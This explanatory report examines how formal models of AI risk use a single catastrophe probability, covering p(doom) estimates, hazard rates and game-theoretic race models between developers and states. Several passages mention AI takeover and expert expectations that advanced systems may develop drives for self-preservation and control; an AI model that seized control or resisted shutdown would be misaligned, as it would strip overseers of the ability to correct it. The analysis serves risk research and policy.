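# What a Single Catastrophe Probability Leaves Out of Models of AI Risk

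## What the single number is, and when it is enough

Formal models of AI risk describe mathematically how the choices of AI developers and governments change the chance that advanced AI does harm on a very large scale. Economists, game theorists and philosophers build them to answer practical questions, such as how much a developer should spend on safety, whether rivals can trust each other to slow down, and when a powerful system is safe enough to launch. Many of these models reduce everything that could go wrong to a single catastrophe probability, the chance of one all-or-nothing disaster. In debates about AI, most people call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

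The term reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, said the odds of human extinction within the next decade were above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researchers had shared such figures for years, often as shorthand for great uncertainty, but people outside the labs took them as a safety warning.

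### The basic formula

In its plainest form the calculation is

expected value = (1 − p) × V

where p is the probability of disaster and V is the value of success. An expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The disaster has a term too, p × 0, which vanishes because the modeller has set the value of failure at zero.

"Value" here means utility, a scale of a decision-maker's preferences, including those about gambles. If someone is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a coin toss between success and disaster, the middling outcome has half the utility of success.

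The probability p expresses a person's subjective degree of belief, since there are no past cases of AI catastrophe to count. We would normally test such a belief by the bets the person accepts or by their record as a forecaster, but neither test works well here. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts is to fix a measure and a deadline and then wait. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) points out that this is not much help with forecasts of human extinction.

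The decision-maker chooses a level of safety. A higher level lowers p, but it usually slows development or costs money, so V falls as well. Suppose more safety work would cut p from 10% to 5%. The factor (1 − p) would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, so the work is worth doing as long as it lowers V by less than about 5.3%.

Modellers like this form because it gives sharp answers from few inputs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report series on tamper-resistant AI chips, ask when two rival blocs would keep an agreement to restrain AI development. They give cooperation a value of 1, and both catastrophe and losing the race a value of 0. A bloc that secretly breaks the agreement can expect

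U(W) × (1 − p) × P(W|D)

where U(W) is the value of winning the race and P(W|D) is the chance of winning it after defecting first. The agreement is stable if this product is below 1. With U(W) at 1.5 and p at 10%, cheating pays only for a bloc that rates its chance of winning above 74%. Two guesses have produced a threshold that diplomats could argue about, and a reader who dislikes the 10% can put in another figure and see what changes.

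### Adding time

Nothing in the formula tells us when the disaster might happen. For that, modellers use a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the hazard at time t as m(t) and the probability of surviving until t as M(t). In each short interval dt, survival shrinks by the fraction m(t)dt. Accumulating those losses gives M(t) = exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of m over the whole period. The probability that the catastrophe has happened by then is

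P = 1 − exp(−H).

When H is small, P is nearly equal to it. For example, an H of 0.1 gives a P of 9.5%. As H grows, P falls further below it, because additional hazard matters only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. An H of 1 gives a P of 63%, and an H of 2 gives 86%.

What an estimate means depends heavily on the period it covers. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years implies about 1.05% a year, while 10% over 75 years implies 0.14%. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore disagree about the yearly risk by a factor of seven. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, a collection of public estimates by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns that people often leave out the time horizon.

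A constant hazard, however small, makes extinction eventually certain. Growiec and Prettner note that the expected wait is then 1/m, or a hundred years at 1% a year. Permanent survival is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough for the cumulative hazard H to stay finite. This makes the difference between preventing a disaster and postponing it precise. In this report's own example, a hazard of 1% a year lasts ten years and then disappears. Halving the hazard cuts the eventual probability of extinction from 9.5% to 4.9%. Delaying the whole ten-year period by five years leaves the eventual probability at 9.5%, but the probability over the first ten years still falls to 4.9%, so a measurement limited to those years would not distinguish the two changes.

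### Several events under one name

Estimates of p(doom) also differ in which outcomes they count as doom. According to PauseAI, the term most often refers to AI taking over from humanity, but it can also refer to other outcomes, such as mass death from an engineered weapon, social collapse after a cyberattack, or nuclear war. Growiec and Prettner say that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, but define doom in their own model as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Aarne and Petrie include loss of control over AI, destructive conflict between the racing powers, and catastrophic misuse, and assign them all a utility of zero.

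So one person can be listed with several values. Growiec and Prettner list Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at about 50%, while Axios gives his estimate as 10–20%. A note in PauseAI's list explains most of the gap. Hinton had said "kinda 50-50" about *good outcomes for humanity*, and humanity could miss a good outcome in many ways without going extinct.

Paul Christiano's case is better documented. Christiano once led work at OpenAI on alignment, which means making language models act as people intend, and joined the company's board in September 2026. Growiec and Prettner also put Christiano at "about 50%", citing PauseAI's list. The figure comes from a podcast interview in which Christiano spoke of "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023). Also in 2023, Christiano published separate estimates for separate events to clear up confusion caused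 by numbers quoted on a podcast.

| Event | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover: AI systems that do not share human values govern the world | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

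The 46% is the sum of takeover (22%), mass death without takeover (9%) and other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia (15%). It is close to an estimate of permanent loss, meaning the lasting destruction of most of humanity's future prospects, by extinction or otherwise. It is the only figure near 50%. For a reader who follows Growiec and Prettner's footnote and thinks of extinction, the relevant figure is 20% or less. Under their broader definition, it is about 31%, the sum of takeover and mass death without takeover. This sum is the report's own, and it assumes that a takeover is permanent and that the death of most people counts as extinction.

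Christiano did not claim much precision, and admitted to giving 33% one day and 66% another. That variation could easily explain the difference between 46% and 50%, but not the difference between 20% and 46%, because Christiano gave those two figures on the same day for different events. Christiano still distinguished between loss of control and mass death in a statement on joining the OpenAI board, quoted by Axios, which said that without more robust alignment, building superintelligence would lead to permanent loss of control, and that in that case "most people could die".

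People disagree about AI itself as well as about definitions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 invited. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Respondents reported how well they knew eight technical concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and rated their agreement with nine statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again.

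The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risk. Other experts saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even so, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who knew the safety literature less well worried less. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" (the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on) well or fairly well. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The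 readings changed opinions only slightly, too little to establish an effect.

Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. I would be cautious about that conclusion, because the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated is 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The sample included safety researchers, who know the terms and chose their work partly out of concern, and experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also rated their agreement with the nine statements on a five-point scale, without giving probabilities or distinguishing extinction from lesser catastrophes. The survey is therefore evidence about why experts worry more or less, but it cannot show how much of the spread in p(doom) comes from people answering different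 questions.

### The case for one number

A careful modeller can remove the ambiguity by defining the event. The formula still has room for only one failure, though many are possible. Aarne and Petrie concede that real outcomes are not binary, but argue that for any more complicated set of outcomes, some single probability of catastrophe leads to the same conclusions.

The argument follows from the way utility works. Put success at 1 and total disaster at 0, and let the severity of a failure be the share of value it destroys. A failure with probability p₁ and severity s₁ lowers expected value by p₁ × s₁. With several mutually exclusive failures the expected value is 1 − (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …). A world whose only danger is total disaster, with probability q, has an expected value of 1 − q. The two are equally good when

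q = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

This q is the equivalent probability, the chance of total disaster that one decision-maker would rate exactly as bad as the actual mix. The mathematics is sound, provided that zero marks the worst outcome in the mix. If some futures are worse than extinction, their severity is above 1 on a scale that ends at extinction, and q can exceed 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) allows for such futures in its discussion of astronomical suffering.

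In an example made up for this report, one world faces a 10% chance of extinction, and another faces a 20% chance of a failure that everyone survives but that destroys half of what is valued. The equivalent probability is 10% in both, since 0.10 × 1 = 0.20 × 0.5. The table assumes that prevention halves the chance of failure and that repair recovers half of any loss that leaves survivors.

| | 10% chance of extinction | 20% chance of losing half |
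|---|---|---|
| Equivalent probability | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction | 10% | 0% |
| Equivalent probability after prevention | 5% | 5% |
| Equivalent probability after repair work | 10% | 5% |

For someone who weighs losses as the example does and can only buy prevention, the two worlds are equivalent, and the single number leaves out nothing relevant. For someone who cares only about survival, the danger is 10% in one world and zero in the other. A government with money for repair should spend it only in the second world, but it could not learn this from the 10% figure.

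### When the defence holds

The defence needs one decision-maker, a mix of outcomes that policy does not change, and no later choices that depend on what happened.

Severity is a value judgement, so people who agree on the facts can still have different equivalent probabilities. On Christiano's estimates, someone who counts only the death of most people as a loss gets 20%, while someone who counts every irreversible failure as a total loss gets 46%. Giving full weight to mass death and half weight to the other failures yields 33% (the report's own calculation, with weights chosen for illustration). These differences are larger between rivals, since one side's success may be the other's defeat. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, although their model gives both outcomes the same value. If defeat kept half the value of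 cooperation and their other figures were unchanged, the report calculates that cheating would become worthwhile at a 61% chance of winning rather than 74%, so the agreement would be easier to break than their model implies.

Policy can change how severe failures are on average, as well as how likely they are. The equivalent probability is the overall chance of failure multiplied by the average severity, and a model in which safety only lowers p holds that average fixed. This is reasonable for a measure that makes all failures rarer in the same proportion. But much of the benefit of backup systems, medical stockpiles and the means to shut down a faulty model comes after something has gone wrong. A measure could even make small accidents rarer and a large one more likely. The modeller can work out a new q for each policy, but only by going back to the full list of outcomes, so using a single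 number saves no work.

Later choices cause a different problem, because the value of a survivable failure depends partly on what people do next. They can investigate it, tighten the rules or abandon the technology. A modeller can include the best response in the utility of that outcome, but a good response depends on monitoring, institutions and spare capacity that people have to build beforehand. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters give separate probabilities for losses caused by AI, from a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Such figures trace an exceedance curve, which gives, for each size of loss, the probability of a loss at least that large. One advantage, Harford argues, is that we can observe the smaller losses and perhaps learn from them about the larger ones. We could not do this if the only possible failure were total, because no smaller losses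 would come first and nobody would survive to learn from it.

Four questions apply to any model built on a single catastrophe probability. The first is how bad a failure is, and whether the model allows for partial losses or treats every failure as total. The second is how repairable the failure is. A failure is recoverable if the world can later return to roughly the prospects it had before. Grey and Segerie use this to distinguish catastrophes that may strike a tenth of humanity or more but allow eventual recovery from existential ones that do not. The third question is whether a failure harms everyone, whoever caused it, or mainly the developer responsible. The fourth is whether safety work prevents the failure, by lowering the cumulative hazard, or only postpones it.

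## The 2013 race model: one safety level, one disaster

A race model is a game in which several developers trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple one for AI, and many later models start from it. The model uses the basic formula almost unchanged, except that choosing more safety lowers a developer's chance of winning.

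### How the race works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't change these probabilities, because only the first AI matters.

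A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever caused it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so a team doesn't care who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is a lot if capabilities run from 0 to 1 but very little if they run from 0 to 10.

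### The equilibrium when nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In support of this assumption, Armstrong and colleagues point out that AI researchers know what resources they have, but not how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it.

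Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, since the AI succeeds with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n.

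In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety and there is no disaster at all.

The derivation also shows why extra teams make this race more dangerous. A team's gain from reducing safety does not depend on n, but its expected loss falls as n grows, because it bears the extra risk only when it would have won anyway. With five teams, that happens a fifth of the time.

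The race model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lacks this property. In it, the players' unsafe activity threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams take more precautions. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the best two teams. This level is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by trying to overtake.

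The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated for this report from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information is dangerous, and ignorance is safest in every row. But they noticed an exception in the last row, where more information can reduce the risk. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know their own capabilities are safer if they also know their rivals'. With private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With public information, the winner takes large risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability. Which situation is more common depends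 on μ and e.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the exception is much broader when luck helps decide the winner. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Their model gives the team with the lower score some chance, and a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the 2013 model. In their worked example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

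Openness has two effects. Rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but they sacrifice safety when they discover that they are nearly level. Luck weakens the second effect, because a small sacrifice of safety no longer decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour disclosure early on, when progress is uncertain, and consider secrecy safer near the finish. However, they also find that not knowing their own strength would leave states no worse off, and often better off.

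Their historical cases are weaker support. One is the missile race of the 1950s, in which the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the United States, believing itself behind, built faster. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets 4. This shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but we learn little from it about how carefully either side handled its missiles, which is what s stands for. Emery-Xu and colleagues also concede that decisiveness is hard to measure.

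They also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, the race becomes riskier because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

### Making the failure milder

All of these results assume that a disaster leaves nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues briefly let its severity vary, because democracies may mind a disaster more than autocracies do, and prove that safety rises or stays the same as the average severity increases. A milder disaster should therefore be more likely, but their result doesn't establish whether the expected loss would rise or fall.

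The 2013 model is simple enough that the answer can be calculated, and the calculation below is this report's own. Suppose a failure leaves everyone with a fraction f of the value of success, no matter which team caused it. The severity of the failure is then 1 − f. The rest of the model is unchanged, including the value of a rival's success. No team knows any team's capability, not even its own.

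Lowering safety by ε still gains a team εse/μ. The value left after a failure drops out of this term, because the team would receive it whether it or its rival had won. The cost does change. The additional failures now destroy only 1 − f each, so the cost is ε(1 − f)/n. Setting the two equal gives

s = (1 − f)μ/(en)

and the expected loss is the chance of failure times its severity, (1 − s)(1 − f). This is the loss to an outsider who values any team's success at 1.

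| Two teams, μ = 1 | Safety level | Chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, failure leaves nothing | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| e = 1, failure leaves half | 0.25 | 75% | 0.375 |
| e = 0.5, failure leaves nothing | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| e = 0.5, failure leaves half | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |

At e = 1, halving the severity raises the chance of failure from 50% to 75%. Each team takes more risk because a disaster would harm it less, while winning is worth just as much. The expected loss still falls by a quarter, although someone who looked only at the chance of failure would conclude that the world had become more dangerous. In the terms of the previous section, the equivalent probability falls from 50% to 37.5%.

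The teams' extra risk-taking still cancels half of the benefit of the milder failure. Without it, the expected loss would have halved to 0.25. At e = 0.5, the extra risk-taking outweighs the benefit. The threat of total disaster had kept both teams perfectly safe, but with the milder failure they run a 50% chance of losing half of everything. In this model, making failures survivable can therefore leave people better or worse off, depending on how much the teams dislike losing the race.

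At e = 1, a rival's success is worth 0 to a team while a failure is now worth 0.5, so both teams would prefer a failure to a rival's success. This matters because Armstrong and colleagues exclude teams that hate each other this much, which in their notation means an enmity above 1. Behaviour depends on the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. This ratio, the effective enmity, is e/(1 − f), or 2 in this case.

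Suppose instead that defeat and disaster both become less bad, and remain equally bad. Then e falls to 0.5 as f rises to 0.5, which is the change from the first row of the table to the last. The chance of disaster stays at 50% and the expected loss halves. So a milder disaster leads teams to take more risk only if they still dread defeat as much as before. This also assumes that all the teams share the loss, and the incentives change again if the harm falls only on the developer that caused it.

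### Speed and risk on arrival

The 2013 model has a winner but no arrival date, so its results are the same whether the first AI arrives next year or in fifty years. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of cutting corners on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives from its effect on how likely AGI is to bring doom when it does. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

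Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Below that size, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A firm values its own safe AGI at 1, a rival's safe AGI at 0, a world without AGI at 0, and doom at −3. If the risk on arrival is p, achieving AGI is worth (1 − p) − 3p to the firm, which is zero when p is 25%. More firms mean a higher p, and the critical market size is the number of firms at which p reaches 25%. If a crowded market pushes p to 30%, achieving AGI first is worth −0.2, and every firm would prefer that nobody did. But a rival achieving it at the same level of risk is worth −0.9 to the firm, so dropping out only makes sense if the others drop out too.

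Dziuda gave the same reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. They also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each firm slow down without falling behind. Nothing like this can occur in the 2013 model, where a win is never worth less than zero and somebody always builds the AI.

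The critical size also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI more dangerous on arrival only when the number of firms is above the critical size. With fewer firms, each can put some of the extra resources into safety, so AGI arrives safer. Limits on computing power would therefore delay AGI in any market, but would make it riskier in a concentrated one. There, the chance of doom within ten years could fall even as the eventual danger rose.

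Doom is still a single event of a fixed size, but the account of timing has become more detailed. Other recent models let firms adjust their speed as the race goes on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one such model, by Fudenberg and Koh.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Race models usually predict bad outcomes, and critics of a moratorium on superintelligence use the same logic when they argue that each state is better off racing whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model quite close to the 2013 one. Two states compete, safety slows them down, and only the winner's safety level, s, matters. A state can race, with s = 0.85 and hence a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, with s = 1. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and in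 a catastrophe each state loses C, which has no upper limit. As in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the winner is determined partly by luck.

The outcome depends mainly on C. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) where small leads count for a lot. From the formulas that Roussel and colleagues give, this report calculates the following thresholds:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Preemption".
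- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. This is the world of "Trust", and diplomacy decides which way it goes.
- If C is above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does, which is "Safe Harmony".

When one state is well ahead, there can be a fourth world, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

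So a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if catastrophe is bad enough. The unlimited cost, which Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, is a smaller change than it seems. Utility has no natural zero, and the outcome again depends on the ratio of the loss from a rival's win to the loss from a disaster. Here that ratio is W/(1 + C), or about 0.4 at C = 1.6. In the 2013 model, two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.4 already choose full safety. Raising C runs the severity calculation in the other direction, with a worse disaster making the rivals more careful.

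Other assumptions affect the result more. One is that a pause is perfectly safe and that a state loses nothing by pausing except its position in the race. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk and no loss from the delay, which is a generous description of a moratorium. If a mutual pause reduced the value of winning by a tenth, the threshold for cooperation would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 (this report's calculation, for the same two states).

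The all-or-nothing choice matters more. Roussel and colleagues defend it as closer to how governments decide, but it rules out the most tempting form of cheating, which is to skip a few precautions while the other side observes all of them. If the two states could choose any safety level, mutual full safety would, by this report's calculation, be stable only when C is at least 4. When C is between 1.6 and 4, neither state would break the agreement by racing outright, but each would gain by reducing its safety slightly. A real moratorium would have the same weakness if inspectors could detect a large training run but not a slightly careless one.

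The 15% is also less reliable than it looks. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 10% or higher. Those researchers were judging the future of AI as a whole, under whatever policies they expected, rather than comparing the risk under a race with the risk under a pause.

Finally, Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people think, because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which has over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, and the new government institutes for AI safety. (Two of the seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.) This is good evidence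 that people are more worried. But worry can rise because a catastrophe seems worse or because it seems more likely, and the two have different effects in this model. If it seems worse, C is higher, which always favours pausing. If racing instead carried a 30% risk, with C unchanged, the threshold for joining a mutual pause would fall from 1.6 to 0.6, but the threshold for pausing alone would rise from 8.9 to about 21 (again this report's calculation). The second threshold rises because a more reckless racer is also faster in the model, so a state that pauses alone is more likely to lose.

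## Who is harmed: shared and private loss in two race models

In the race models discussed so far, a failure is a shared loss, which harms every player, whoever caused it. A private loss falls only on the developer responsible, as when a faulty product bankrupts its maker but leaves its competitors unharmed. The difference affects how much a developer gains from caution, since caution gives it no protection from a shared disaster that a rival causes.

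### A race to deploy when both players share the ruin

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, such as the United States and China, that must each decide when to deploy AGI. The leader deploys first, at a cost I, and the other player is the follower. The AGI works as intended with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and is then worth V. The follower receives a share S of that value. If the AGI fails, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are:

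- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan expects S to be close to zero, because the first AGI would let its owner dominate the other side militarily and economically.

A player wants to lead when leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. With S at zero, the difference is πV − I, and the players race to deploy once V exceeds I/π. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The severity of a failure has no effect on the decision to race, though its probability still has a small effect because a failed system earns nothing.

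A player without a rival would get zero by not deploying, so it would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π, a threshold that rises with D. In the "suicide region", Tan's name for the range between the two thresholds, players deploy even though they expect a loss. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait longer still, until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

The table gives the thresholds for an example made up for this report, with I = 10, π = 80% and S = 0.

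| Cost of ruin to each player (D) | Rivals deploy when V exceeds | A player without a rival waits for | A planner waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Suppose V is 30 and D is 100. Leading is worth −6 and following is worth −20, so each player would rather deploy than let the other do it, although both would prefer that nobody did. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −186 and −200. The gap is still 14, so the players behave as before. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe doesn't restrain the race and only widens the range of values at which players deploy at an expected loss.

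### Would the rival deploy anyway?

The cancellation depends on the follower's payoff. Tan assumes that a player who holds back will see the rival deploy a system that is just as dangerous. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r, and that otherwise nobody does. By this report's calculation, with S at zero, a player should deploy when V exceeds

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π.

If r is 1, this is Tan's threshold for rivals, and if r is 0, it is the threshold for a player without one. For values in between, the threshold depends on the size of the disaster. In the example, a 10% chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold from 12.5 to 15 when D is 100, to 37.5 when D is 1,000 and to 262.5 when D is 10,000. So Tan's result holds exactly only if the players are certain about each other, and the worse the disaster, the less doubt is needed to overturn the result.

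Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence fits this reading. A state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect peace to continue, so D doesn't cancel, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan's formula for that case is the formula above with r = 0.

The loss from ruin, D, also matters again if the players' systems are not equally safe. Tan considers a player who believes its system is safer than its rival's. If it rates its chance of success at 80% and the rival's at 70%, and D is 100, its threshold in the example falls from 12.5 to zero. It would deploy a worthless system just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and attributes it to AI company leaders who justify racing by saying they care more about safety. If the player instead rates the rival's chance of success at 90%, it should wait until V reaches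 25. In general, D affects the decision to the extent that deploying adds to the danger the player would face anyway.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, also assume a shared loss, but allow both sides to hold back. Two countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, while a country that stays at baseline against an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country's expected payoffs are:

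| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Tan's cancellation appears in the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates. The country loses c whatever it does, so it should accelerate too. In the left-hand column, where the rival holds back, the country loses c only if it accelerates, so accelerating is worthwhile only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, the game has two Nash equilibria, in which either both accelerate or both hold back. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 25% for x, the threshold between the two games is a c of 20.

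Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. That is a good reason to think r is high, but r could still be below 1. Tan also accepts that reliable inspections could change the players' behaviour. A leader who knows that its rival cannot deploy for a long time can again weigh the harm of ruin. Tan expects this restraint to end near the finish, when a country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

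Abraham and colleagues find something similar when they repeat their game over many rounds. The countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives, and cooperation can survive a prisoner's dilemma if the cautious programme earns more. This report's calculations use the values above with c at 10 and assume that each country sticks to one programme throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the cautious programme must earn at least 1.1 more per round than defecting would. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 10 more. Root (2026) likewise concludes, in another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding cumulative existential risk to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

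*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, applies this reasoning to the popular argument that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. If one side builds it while the other pauses, the builder's expected payoff is (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the probability of doom, W is the value of winning, and D is the loss from doom. This is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D), and neither side then has a reason to break a mutual pause. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

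The cost of losing to the rival doesn't affect this threshold, but it affects how much trust a pause requires. This report's own calculation assumes that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If p is 20%, a side should pause if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause. If p is 11%, just above the threshold, it needs to be 90% confident that the other will pause. An agreement can therefore be stable in theory and still fail because neither side is confident enough that the other will keep it.

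Polborn's model produces both the pessimistic and the hopeful result. The most reckless player determines the danger for everyone, so anyone more careful loses ground without making anybody safer. All players therefore end up equally reckless, and maximum recklessness is always a Nash equilibrium, however bad the catastrophe. But when players are equally reckless, any player who goes further increases the danger, so there can be safer equilibria too, and in these the size of the loss matters.

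In Polborn's worked example, the risk rises in proportion to the unsafe activity. For two players, the formula for the safest equilibrium simplifies to a catastrophe probability of

αv/(αv + 4 + 2v).

Here v is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, as judged by the player most eager to win, and α measures how strongly a technical advantage decides the contest. With v at 0.1 and α at 3, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7%. Making the catastrophe twice as bad halves v and cuts the probability to 3.5%. With α at 30, when a small advantage is nearly decisive, the same change cuts it from 42% to 27%. If both players had a v of 0.01, the probability at an α of 3 would be 0.7%, but if one had a v of 0.01 and the other 0.1, it would still be 6.7%.

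In the 2013 race model, too, a worse shared disaster makes teams more careful. Each team chooses how safe its AI will be, so it suffers the full consequences of its own carelessness whenever it wins. Tan's players, by contrast, choose only whether to go first with a system whose safety is fixed. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high enough hazard can stop a race. Severity can therefore matter even when the loss is shared.

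### Tan's remedies and the claim about warning shots

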